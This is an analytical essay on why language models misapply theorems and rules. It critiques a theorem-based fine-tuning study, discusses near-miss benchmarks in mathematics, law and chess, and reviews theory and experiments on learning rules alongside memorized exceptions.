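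The misleading questions need careful wording, because a right triangle in which B is 60 degrees could have its right angle at another corner, and then the theorem does apply. The probe also uses questions about the theorem, not triangles to solve, so a model could pass it and still square and add when solving a problem. Similarly, the tool-using model gave the new discount correctly and then calculated with the old one.

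The probe for entity misassignment uses a circle with centre O and diameter AC. B is another point on the circle, and AP is the tangent at A. The model has to judge whether a given angle is 90 degrees. Angle OAP is 90 degrees because a tangent is perpendicular to the radius it meets, and angle ABC is 90 degrees because AC is a diameter. Angles BAP and BCO are not 90 degrees. For example, if BCO is 40 degrees and P is on the same side of AC as B, then BAP is also 40 degrees.

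Models often chose BAP or BCO anyway. Peng and colleagues suggest that words such as "tangent" and "circle" trigger the answer "90 degrees" without specifying which angle it belongs to. They report that the models already did this before fine-tuning and that ordinary SFT made it worse. They ran both probes on the original models and on models after ordinary SFT, but not on the theorem-trained ones, which would have been the most direct test of their remedy.

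### How the theorem data describe a condition

The training data for the remedy come from two collections, MATH (competition problems) and GeoQA (geometry questions with diagrams). A language model reads each training problem with its solution and names the theorems involved. A further prompt then contains a theorem's name and instructions to write a definition, all the conditions, a formal explanation, at least two worked examples and one counterexample with the violated condition identified. This produced about 6,400 entries from MATH and 3,800 from GeoQA.

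Peng and colleagues think of each theorem as having three parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \text{Cond}, \text{Map}, \text{Exec} \rangle$$

Cond is the set of conditions for applying a theorem, Map matches the theorem's variables to the objects in a problem, and Exec derives the conclusion. For the Pythagorean theorem, Cond would require one angle to be 90 degrees, Map would identify the side opposite that angle as the hypotenuse, and Exec would add the squares of the other two sides.

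One printed entry covers similar polygons, which have equal corresponding angles and proportional sides. Its conditions include having the same number of sides and listing the corners in matching order. An example compares a triangle with corners at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3) to one with corners at (0,0), (8,0) and (0,6), whose sides are twice as long. The counterexample moves the last corner from (0,6) to (0,5), so the sides are no longer proportional. This is a good near-miss because only one number changes.

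But the model never has to decide whether the theorem applies to an unlabelled near-miss. The prompt in this entry names the theorem and asks for an analysis of it, and the model learns to write the whole entry, including a counterexample that the text already labels as one. Entity mapping gets even less direct practice. Peng and colleagues describe it as a dedicated component, but their prompt doesn't ask for it separately, and the two theorem entries they print have no field for it. Any mapping takes place inside the worked examples.

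The data also include more than 8,000 chains of two to five theorems. Each chain derives a new theorem from known ones and gives its conditions, two examples and a counterexample. The chains are meant to teach a model to check that each step's conclusion satisfies the next step's premises. In the circle above, for instance, the diameter AC guarantees a right angle at B, so the Pythagorean theorem applies to triangle ABC.

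The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast between theorems and instances than exists in the data. Each entry includes at least two worked examples, so the MATH entries alone contain about 12,800 instances. The model is therefore still training on examples, although they differ from those in the original problems and come with a stated rule.

### Accuracy after theorem training

The table gives accuracy in percent before fine-tuning, after ordinary SFT, and after theorem training, in that order. All fine-tuning used LoRA on every layer.

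| Test | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 30.6 / 23.4 / 39.4 | 40.4 / 35.6 / 45.2 | 40.6 / 44.4 / 55.0 |
| GSM1K (basic arithmetic) | 56.3 / 39.0 / 57.2 | 73.9 / 64.2 / 76.1 | 39.9 / 26.7 / 41.4 |
| AGIEval-SAT | 58.6 / 57.3 / 65.0 | 72.3 / 65.5 / 73.6 | 43.2 / 38.2 / 50.3 |
| AGIEval-Math | 27.6 / 25.1 / 35.8 | 38.5 / 33.1 / 45.6 | 13.0 / 15.1 / 19.3 |
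| LiveBench (mathematics) | 35.6 / 45.4 / 42.4 | 47.9 / 47.9 / 52.3 | 39.7 / 31.0 / 37.6 |
| Omni-Math | 11.6 / 5.2 / 13.6 | 17.3 / 17.1 / 18.1 | 7.3 / 6.3 / 9.2 |

Theorem training did better than ordinary SFT in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was the smaller Llama on LiveBench, where ordinary SFT scored 45.4% and theorem training 42.4%. Theorem training also improved on the original model in every comparison except Mistral on LiveBench. Peng and colleagues trained each model once and give no error bars, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the gains on MATH-500 are too large and consistent to be noise.

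Ordinary SFT is a weak baseline here because it lowered accuracy in 14 of the 18 cases. On GSM1K, theorem training scores 12 to 18 points higher than SFT but only one or two points higher than the original models, so most of its advantage over SFT on arithmetic comes from avoiding the accuracy loss that SFT caused.

The GeoQA results varied with the model and with which layers were trained. Peng and colleagues trained models that accept images, using only the text of the theorems, and tested them on questions with diagrams. Their best result came from training only some of the layers, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 49.5% to 69.7%. With all layers trained, as in the table above, the 7B model reached 66.9%, but the 3B model went from 36.0% to 35.5%. Ordinary SFT lowered the 7B model's score to 38.8% but raised Gemma-3-4B's from 23.2% to 31.9%. Theorem training on all layers raised Gemma-3-4B's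 score to 35.7%.

### Did the models make fewer premise errors?

Accuracy can rise for many reasons, so Peng and colleagues also counted the two kinds of error in the models' answers. The counts are per 100 answers, again before fine-tuning, after ordinary SFT and after theorem training. A single answer can contain several errors.

| Model and test | Premise errors | Entity errors |
|---|---|---|
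| Llama 3B, MATH-500 | 45.4 / 48.0 / 43.0 | 46.8 / 58.6 / 42.2 |
| Llama 3B, GSM1K | 19.0 / 17.1 / 13.2 | 40.0 / 56.9 / 43.5 |
| Llama 3B, AGIEval-SAT | 24.1 / 24.1 / 18.6 | 30.5 / 35.9 / 22.7 |
| Llama 3B, LiveBench | 53.8 / 69.6 / 55.4 | 64.1 / 79.9 / 62.0 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 66.0 / 57.2 / 56.0 | 76.4 / 59.2 / 61.4 |
| Mistral, GSM1K | 18.4 / 21.8 / 16.8 | 43.7 / 61.4 / 48.7 |
| Mistral, AGIEval-SAT | 31.4 / 23.2 / 15.5 | 37.7 / 36.8 / 29.5 |
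| Mistral, LiveBench | 73.1 / 71.2 / 71.2 | 73.4 / 70.4 / 63.0 |

These numbers give little support to the claim that ordinary SFT makes models worse at checking premises. SFT increased premise errors relative to the original models in three of the eight settings, reduced them in four and left them unchanged in one. Entity errors support the claim better, since they rose in five settings.

Theorem training led to fewer premise errors than ordinary SFT in seven of eight settings, but the difference was often small. On MATH-500's 500 problems, the theorem-trained Llama got 44 more right than the original model and made 12 fewer premise errors and 23 fewer entity errors. These are net changes, so they don't strictly limit how much better premise checking contributed, but they make it hard to believe that it explains most of the gain. Mistral's gain on MATH-500 is even harder to explain this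 way. Its accuracy was 10.6 points higher after theorem training than after ordinary SFT, yet premise errors fell by only 1.2 per 100 answers and entity errors rose by 2.2. The best evidence for theorem training as a remedy is Mistral on AGIEval-SAT, where premise errors were half as frequent as before fine-tuning.

Longer answers give a model more chances to make an error. On LiveBench, the smaller Llama's answers averaged 1,275 tokens after ordinary SFT and 653 after theorem training. The model therefore made about 0.55 premise errors per 1,000 tokens after ordinary SFT and 0.85 after theorem training, which reverses the ranking. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because padding or repetition can make a long answer's error rate per token misleadingly low. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their counts can depend on answer length.

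Peng and colleagues don't explain how they detected the errors, which is hard to do. The proof benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) defines theorem misapplication as invoking a theorem "without verifying its prerequisites or while violating them". Using the Pythagorean theorem on a right triangle without mentioning the right angle counts as an error under the first half of that definition, even if the answer is correct. Peng and colleagues' definition of premise oversight also depends on verification. If their count includes unverified premises that happen to be true, it could stay high while accuracy improves, and the small drop on MATH-500 would be less damaging to their argument.

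Automatic detection can also miss serious errors. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) checked eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for research questions and found an unjustified premise in each by hand. They then had a program search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", with a second model judging each flagged sentence. This method found the problem in only four proofs. One proof it missed applied a genuine integral formula to a case with an extra term that the theorem doesn't cover. The proof stated and named the formula correctly, so there was no suspicious phrase to flag. A checker would have to compare the theorem's conditions with the problem to catch this mistake.

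### Other explanations for the gain

In Peng and colleagues' theorem training set, only the names of the theorems come from the training problems. The prompt that produces the explanations contains nothing but the name, so the definitions, conditions, examples and counterexamples come from whatever the writing model already knew. Peng and colleagues nevertheless write that their two training sets share an identical knowledge source and that theorem training merely reorganizes it. Their comparison therefore involves a difference in the source of the mathematics as well as in its presentation. A fairer baseline would be ordinary SFT on solutions that the same model had written to the same problems.

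The style of the text may also matter. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) found that the success of SFT depends strongly on how well the teacher's outputs fit the tendencies of the model being trained, and less on how capable the teacher is. Hou and colleagues' results on mathematics also depended heavily on which model had written the solutions. Perhaps the theorem entries simply disrupt Llama and Mistral less than the original datasets' solutions do.

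Something also seems to have gone wrong in the ordinary SFT runs. On Omni-Math, the smaller Llama's answers grew from an average of 463 tokens to 1,504, while its accuracy fell from 11.6% to 5.2%. The sample answers Peng and colleagues print for this kind of training are mostly short, so some of the others may have run on without finishing, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to theorems. Training may also have stopped too early, since Ren and colleagues saw performance outside the training subject dip and then recover with longer SFT.

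An ablation, which removes one ingredient and repeats the training, could settle some of this. Peng and colleagues varied which layers they trained, but never removed the conditions, the counterexamples or the chains. *Learning Theorem Rationale for Improving the Mathematical Reasoning Capability* (Sheng, Li and Zeng, 2025) describes an earlier method with a similar aim, but its ablations concern how to generate the data. A direct test would be to train one model on the full entries and another on entries without conditions or counterexamples, then give both the same near-misses. If the two did equally well, the conditions would not be what helped.

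### Correct answers and faulty theorems

The paper's own examples of success are another reason for doubt. One problem asks for the roots of $(x-3)^3 + (x-7)^3 = (2x-10)^3$, which are 3, 5 and 7. The theorem-trained model gives all three, but expands the right-hand side incorrectly:

$$(2x-10)^3 = 8x^3 - 120x^2 + 400x - 1000$$

The term $400x$ should be $600x$. Moving everything to one side, the model gets $6x^3 - 90x^2 + 226x - 630$, where the coefficient of $x$ should be 426. It then factors out $x - 5$, which is valid only if the polynomial is zero at $x = 5$, but the model's polynomial is $-1000$ there. The remaining factor, $x^2 - 10x + 21$, is a factor of the correct polynomial but not of the one the model wrote, so the correct roots can't have come from the steps shown. The model may have remembered or guessed them, and it used a theorem whose premise was false.

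In a geometry problem, a model given the same kind of training reaches the correct answer of 28 degrees by equating the wrong angles. Because AB equals BC in the triangle, the angles at A and C are equal. The model instead equates the angles at A and B, although the angle at B is 124 degrees. Peng and colleagues present this answer as a success for theorem training, but it contains an entity misassignment. A score based on final answers counts both solutions as correct.

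The training data contain similar mistakes. One derived theorem places D on side BC of a triangle and requires BD to bisect angle ABC, which is impossible because BD lies along one side of that angle. The derivation then uses $\angle BAC = 2\angle BAD$, which would be right if AD were the bisector, and the final formula is correct with AD in place of BD. The model that wrote the entry apparently named the wrong segment as the bisector, and the entry lists the impossible requirement as the theorem's condition. Its counterexample is a triangle in which BD is not the bisector, but this is true of every triangle.

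The other printed chain involves a right triangle with the right angle at C and a circle centred at B that passes through C and crosses AB at D. It derives that angle ACD is half of angle ABC from the inscribed angle theorem. That theorem requires both sides of the angle to be chords of the circle, but AC is a tangent. The conclusion is still true, by the tangent-chord theorem. So one of the two sample chains contains an entity misassignment and the other a premise oversight, both errors that the training is meant to correct. Two samples are too few to show how common such mistakes are among the 8,000 chains. But if they are common, careful attention to conditions is unlikely to be what improved the models.

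### Near-misses in mathematics

Peng and colleagues used no benchmark made up of near-misses. A model could do better on MATH-500 just by remembering more theorems, since exam writers usually intend some standard theorem to apply.

Huang and colleagues, whose round-table problem is a near-miss, built a test of this kind from 279 of the hardest MATH problems. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. A simple edit changed the answer but left the original method intact, while a hard edit made that method fail. The simple edits are a control for the accuracy a model loses merely because a problem is new. The hard versions also look almost as familiar as the simple ones. When the researchers searched for the original problem most similar to each edited version, they nearly always found the one it came from, for both kinds of edit.

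o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple edits and 78.5% on the hard edits. On the same three sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.5%, 58.4% and 38.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.6%, 31.5% and 10.0%. These models are all from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, but the pattern is still useful. For most of the 18 models, the simple edits lowered scores a little and the hard edits lowered them a lot, so remembering answers isn't the main reason they fail on the hard edits.

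MetaMath-13B, a model specialized in mathematics, is an example of instance recall in the same test. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After simple edits, its score on the training problems fell to 7.3%. Because it rarely solved even these simple versions, a hard edit could reveal little about whether it checks conditions.

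The hard edits usually make a problem harder as well as different. Students raised the degree of a polynomial, for example, or made a number too large for trying every case. A model that correctly drops the old method may then fail with the new one. Huang and colleagues therefore examined 20 errors by hand on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, which in their usage includes misapplying an old technique. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the fall from 95.0% to 78.5% probably overstates how often the model failed to check whether its method still applied.

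When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the altered round-table problem 20 times, it solved the problem 10 times. About three of the ten mistakes came from reducing the new question to the old one. A model can evidently notice a changed condition on one attempt and miss it on the next, so one answer to one altered problem is weak evidence of whether it checks a rule's premises. Showing the model the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make it do worse, because the example made it more likely to use the old method.

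A good near-miss also needs a wrong answer that is easy to recognize. In the triangle with sides of 3 and 4, changing B from 90 to 89 degrees breaks the theorem's condition, but the correct third side is about 4.96, so a grader that allows a 1% error would still accept 5. At 60 degrees, the theorem's answer is almost 39% too large, and the grader would reject it.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) makes this a formal requirement. Its "trap" problems change a definition, a sign or the physical regime in a calculation so that the familiar method fails. The familiar method's answer had to differ from the correct one by far more than the grading tolerance, and the differences ranged from 13% to 880%. Each problem also had to state everything a solver needs, and a strong model had to be able to solve it. That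 last requirement excludes ambiguous problems, but it also excludes traps that even the strongest models get wrong, so the test underestimates how susceptible those models are.

### When the condition is a date or a state

Applicability conditions are also common outside mathematics, and in law they often determine which of two conflicting rules governs a case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models choose the right law, using a civil code that replaced earlier laws. The old law generally governs disputes arising from events before the code took effect. But the new law applies if a contract made before that date was still being performed afterwards and the dispute is about the later performance. A model that considers only when the contract was made would wrongly choose the old law. One part of the test is a direct question about which law applies, like Peng and colleagues'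 question about the Pythagorean theorem. This makes it possible to distinguish choosing the wrong law from misapplying the right one.

Which law applies can also depend on the state. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker (2026) compared rules that most US states follow (majority rules), rules that only a few follow (minority rules), and invented rules that none follow. They covered damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, with 8 to 12 sets of facts in each area, written so that changing the rule changes the outcome. For example, most states will enforce a reasonable promise not to work for a competitor, while California generally won't, so the same employee with the same contract can win under one rule and lose under the other.

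The prompt states the rule, so a model that just reasons from it should do about equally well on majority, minority and invented rules. A model that depends only on familiarity should do best on majority rules and worst on invented ones, which can't have been in its training data as the law of any state. Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on invented ones, which fits neither prediction.

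The researchers suggest that a common rule can interfere with a rarer one that contradicts it. This would explain the poor results on minority rules, but an invented rule also contradicts the common one, so it is unclear why models do better on invented rules. A strange rule may make a model rely more on the prompt, while a minority rule may look similar enough to the familiar rule that the model applies the familiar one instead. The invented rules could also just be easier to apply. The number of states that follow a rule only roughly indicates how often it appears in training data. Each area also has at most 12 sets of facts, so a few difficult ones could change a score considerably.

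The study tests existing models and doesn't fine-tune them, so it can't show that SFT caused the interference. It is also closer to a changed-instruction test than to a near-miss, because the researchers decide which rule applies. A stricter version would name the state, give the facts and leave the model to choose the rule, but then a wrong answer could mean that the model had never learned the state's law. Stating the rule in the prompt removes that uncertainty, but it no longer tests whether the model knows when the rule applies.

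A similar comparison in chess covers more cases. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the pieces next to it. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, chose 200 positions in which the best move under standard rules is a serious blunder under atomic rules. On average, moves by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reduced their chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules in the same positions, and more reasoning effort narrowed the gap. The models may have kept playing standard chess, or they may be poor at a game they have rarely seen. The average loss can't distinguish these explanations, but counting how often the models chose the best standard move could, much as the fake environments did for the card game.

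## Rules with exceptions: theory and experiment

A counterexample in the training data, like those in Peng and colleagues' theorem entries, may teach a model where a rule stops applying. Or the model may just store it as an exception, as Du and colleagues' small networks did with wrong sums. Theory partly explains when a learner can learn both a rule and arbitrary exceptions to it. Experiments with language models suggest that it is hard to teach a model an exception without also changing its answers to similar cases.

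### A rule plus random facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, define a learning problem that requires both. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. A hidden "teacher" with weights $w_\star$ labels most of the training examples by a rule, which is to multiply each number by its weight, add the products and take the sign. The other examples, a fraction $\varepsilon$ on average, get a random label:

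$$y = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(w_\star \cdot x) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The random labels stand for facts that no rule predicts, such as the capital of France or the past tense of "go". The learner sees $n$ examples, or $\alpha = n/d$ per input dimension, and nothing marks which labels are random.

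The generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher. The memorization error is the share of randomly labelled training examples whose labels the learner fails to reproduce. If only the generalization error were measured, this would be an ordinary problem of learning from noisy data, and the learner could ignore the random labels.

A small illustration uses $d = 900$ dimensions and $n = 2{,}000$ examples, so $\alpha$ is about 2.2, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The teacher labels about 1,800 examples. The other 200 or so get random labels, about half of which agree with the teacher by chance. The figures for the last three learners come from the paper's formulas for the square loss, which are exact only when $d$ and $n$ are extremely large.

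| Learner | Mistakes on 1,000 new inputs | Mistakes on the 200 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the teacher's weights and nothing else | 0 | 100 |
| Lookup table that guesses on new inputs | 500 | 0 |
| Linear model, tuned for the rule | 208 | 49 |
| Linear model, fitted as closely as possible | 229 | 39 |
| Well-chosen kernel, fitted as closely as possible | 208 | 0 |

Even the best possible learner would make about 201 mistakes on the new inputs, because 2,000 examples are too few to determine 900 weights. The kernel therefore comes close to the best achievable performance on the rule while memorizing every fact. The linear model must trade one off against the other because it separates the two labels with a single flat boundary. Moving an exception to the other side requires tilting the whole boundary, which changes the model's answers on many ordinary inputs. With the hinge loss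 instead, the linear model can fit all 200 random labels in this example, but Farné and colleagues found no setting at which both of its errors were reasonably low.

Kernel regression predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training example and adding up the weighted similarities. For this problem, a simple measure of similarity is enough to represent a wide class of kernels:

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

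Here $\rho$ measures how closely two inputs point in the same direction. It is about 1 for an input compared with itself. For two different random inputs in 900 dimensions, its magnitude is typically about 0.03, and $\rho^2$ is about 0.001. Each of the 2,000 examples contributes a little evidence about the teacher's weights through the $\rho$ term. The $\rho^2$ term is close to zero except at the training example itself, so it works like a lookup table and can correct one label while hardly affecting the others.

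Any kernel with some of this second component fits every training label once the regularization, a penalty on large weights, is close to zero. How well it learns the rule at the same time depends on the balance between the components. For the square loss, the best ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

This ratio is about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so more facts require a larger lookup component. If the ratio is higher, the kernel can learn the rule equally well, but only with so much regularization that it forgets some of the facts. If the ratio is lower, it keeps all the facts but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, there is a slight tradeoff between learning the rule and memorizing the facts at every ratio.

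Random-feature regression passes the input through $p$ fixed random nonlinear functions and trains only the weights that combine their outputs. It approaches kernel regression as $p$ grows, and it can store all the facts only if $p$ is large enough relative to $d$. The learner can use the spare capacity to store exceptions without disturbing its estimate of the rule.

The kernel's error on the rule shrinks slowly with more data, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, reaching about 3% at 100 examples per dimension. The best possible error shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

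In the theory, exceptions are easy to memorize without affecting other inputs, because random inputs in many dimensions have almost nothing in common. Prompts in a fine-tuning set are usually much more alike. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* applies kernel regression to transitive inference, a problem with more closely related inputs. A learner told that A ranks above B and B above C should conclude that A ranks above C. The task also includes one exception to the ranking, which the learner has to memorize.

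Farné and colleagues also tried real images. They trained networks on 6,144 images to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and to memorize random labels for the 1,228 images that showed cars. After training each network, they froze everything except its final layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. A four-layer network remembered every car label at the amount of regularization that was best for telling cats from dogs. A two-layer network with random, untrained features forgot many of them at its own best amount.

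This is encouraging, but the exceptions in the image task are easy to recognize. A network can distinguish pictures of cars from the rest and treat them separately, whereas nothing about an input in the mathematical model shows that its label is random. The image task is closer to learning both addition and the names of capitals than to learning that a theorem fails for one triangle among many that look like it.

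### When memorizing rare cases improves accuracy

In the rules-and-facts model, memorizing a random label is useful only because the evaluation later tests it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorizing labels can also be necessary for accuracy on new data. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For instance, pictures of birds can be grouped by species, and the pictures of each species can be grouped into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

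Suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains exactly one picture from some subpopulation, and the rest of the data gives no good clue to its label. If about one in $n$ pictures comes from this subpopulation, more of them will probably turn up later, and the learner will do better on them if it has memorized the label. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the label is almost useless. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner can only get the benefit in the first by memorizing the label in both.

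Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm $A$:

$$\text{error}(A) \ge \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{single examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

A "single example" is one whose subpopulation appears only once in the training data, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of such a subpopulation. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then single, and failing to fit one raises the expected error by at least $0.47/n$. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 gives an increase of 8 percentage points if the model fits none of them. With ten classes, a guess would be right a tenth of the time, which presumably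 explains why Feldman puts the total increase at about 7 points. This is substantial, since the lowest achievable error in this example is about 15%.

The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If a rare case has only one label and that label is probably right, the learner should memorize it, so it will sometimes memorize a mistake. In a common subpopulation, the learner can detect the mistake from the other examples, and memorizing it can do harm.

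Some experiments support the theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found that image classifiers memorize training examples that considerably improve their accuracy on similar-looking test images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that a model can also combine memorized rare cases. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

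For rules, the most important assumption is that the rest of the data can't predict the label. Irregular verbs fit this assumption well, because a model can't learn "went" from examples like "jumped" and "walked". The triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a 60-degree angle doesn't fit if the model has learned the general formula, because it can calculate the third side, 3.61, without having seen that triangle. Feldman's argument therefore justifies memorizing arbitrary exceptions, but not cases that a rule with the right condition would cover.

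It also relies on memorized labels spreading to similar examples. Memorizing a picture of a rare bird is useful because the learner then labels similar pictures the same way. This spreading causes mistakes when the similar examples should have kept their old label.

### Teaching an exception to even numbers

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, tested how far an exception spreads. They fine-tuned language models to label whole numbers up to 1,000 as "positive" or "negative", words that the prompt describes as arbitrary labels. The prompt also mentions a "modulo type rule", a hint that divisibility matters. Training had two stages:

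| Group | Example | Label in stage one | Label in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers not divisible by 4 | 14 | Positive | Positive |
| Multiples of 4 | 28 | Withheld | Negative |
| Multiples of 5 | 25 | Positive | Positive |
| Multiples of 3 | 27 | Negative | Negative |

The groups don't overlap. For instance, the groups of multiples of 3 and of 5 contain only odd numbers, and the first group contains no multiples of 3 or 5. The stage-one data don't determine the label of 28, because they fit both "even numbers are positive" and "even numbers are positive unless 4 divides them". Stage two adds the exception and repeats examples from the other groups to show that their labels haven't changed.

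Each stage used only 32 examples, half of them positive. Stage one had 8 numbers like 14, 16 like 27 and 8 like 25, and stage two had 8 from each of the four groups. Park and Choi ran 150 training updates per stage and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Their main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 32 billion. They trained each model by full fine-tuning and by LoRA, and also tried putting the examples in the prompt without training.

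After stage one, the models generally labelled multiples of 4, such as 28, positive, although they had never seen that group. After stage two, most had learned to label multiples of 4 negative and still got the multiples of 3 right. But accuracy fell on the two groups that should have stayed positive, and then partly recovered. It generally fell more on numbers like 14 than on multiples of 5 like 25, although one model, Gemma 3 12B, improved on the multiples of 5 under full fine-tuning.

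The test numbers were new, so a model that had only memorized a list of eight multiples of 4 would have kept labelling most other multiples of 4 positive. These models changed their answers on unseen multiples of 4, which means they had learned something more general. But it was too general, because they also changed their answers on numbers like 14, which are not multiples of 4.

The pattern was similar when the examples were in the prompt. Park and Choi started with four positive and four negative examples, then added as many as eight more negative examples, all multiples of 4. As they added more, accuracy rose on multiples of 4 and fell on the two positive groups, again more on numbers like 14 than on numbers like 25. Some of the fall may come from a general bias towards "negative", because the full prompt contains twelve negative examples and only four positive ones. That bias alone wouldn't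 explain why accuracy fell more on numbers like 14.

### The shared-state explanation

To explain the pattern, Park and Choi hypothesize that language models use one internal component for all the inputs they treat alike. They call this the lifted state hypothesis, after lifted probabilistic inference, a technique that does one calculation for a whole group of interchangeable objects. For example, a program reasoning about three penguins can treat them as one group until it learns that one is injured, and then it has to split the group.

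Such a component, or lifted state, has two parts. A filter $z$ determines how strongly an input activates the state, and a value $\phi$ is what the state then contributes to the model's internal representation. For an input $e$ with representation $q(e)$, the contribution is

$$v(e) = a(e)\,\phi, \qquad a(e) = \sigma(z^\top q(e))$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function. In this account, stage one builds a state that pushes even numbers towards "positive". The number 28 activates it too, and so gets the same label without any training on multiples of 4. In stage two, the simplest way to change the answer for 28 is to change the value, but 14 uses the same value and changes along with it. To avoid this, the model has to stop 28 from activating the state, create another state for multiples of 4, or offset the change elsewhere.

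Park and Choi prove a bound on how differently the state can treat the two numbers. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be limits on the difference between their activations before and after stage two, and let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the values at those times. If $\Delta v$ is the change in the state's contribution, then

$$\|\Delta v(14) - \Delta v(28)\| \le \delta_1\|\phi_1\| + \delta_2\|\phi_2\|$$

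Suppose 14 activates the state at 0.9 and 28 activates it at 0.8, before and after training, and training flips the state's value from +1 to −1. The state's contribution to 14 goes from 0.9 to −0.9, a change of −1.8, and its contribution to 28 changes by −1.6. These changes differ by 0.2, the most the bound allows. A state that both numbers activate almost equally therefore can't reverse the answer for one without affecting the other.

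The mathematics is sound, but it gives no firm prediction about accuracy. It covers only one component, and the rest of the model may cancel the change. It also assumes that 14 and 28 keep activating the state to a similar degree. If accuracy on 14 falls, that assumption presumably held, and if accuracy doesn't fall, the model must have separated the two numbers. Accuracy alone can't refute the hypothesis, because either result is compatible with it.

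### Could the last digit explain it?

Numbers like 14 also look more like multiples of 4 than numbers like 25 do. The resemblance is unusually strong in this dataset, where every number in the multiples-of-5 group ends in 5, every number in the multiples-of-3 group ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and all the others end in 2, 4, 6 or 8. A model can therefore get every stage-one label right from the last digit, without learning anything about divisibility by 3. The dataset contains no numbers like 7 or 11, which a model that did this would label negative even though they aren't multiples of 3.

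In stage two, the last digit still gives the right label for 25 and 27, but it can't separate 14 from 28, because multiples of 4 and other even numbers end in each of the same four digits about equally often. The model now has to use the last two digits together, and it has eight examples of each group to learn from. A model that couldn't do this would make mistakes on even numbers but not on multiples of 5. Park and Choi found roughly this asymmetry, but this account doesn't explain why accuracy on multiples of 5 fell at all.

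A model that used only the last digit would score 100% on the two odd groups and average 50% on the two even ones regardless of how it guessed, so its overall average would be 75%. Park and Choi give averages over the four groups but show the accuracy on each group only as curves. They also compared the two-stage training with joint training, which uses the stage-two data from the start.

| Model | Full fine-tuning, two stages | Full fine-tuning, joint | LoRA, two stages | LoRA, joint |
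|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.837 | 0.808 | 0.715 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.756 | 0.697 | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.819 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.800 | 0.690 | 0.654 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.771 |

Most of these averages are within 0.1 of 0.75, the score a model can reach using only the last digit. Full fine-tuning in two stages scored somewhat higher, and five of the seven LoRA models scored lower. Only the largest Gemma with LoRA scored far higher. Averages near 0.75 don't prove that the models used the last digit, since they could have made their mistakes in other groups, but they provide little evidence that most of the models had learned where the exception stops.

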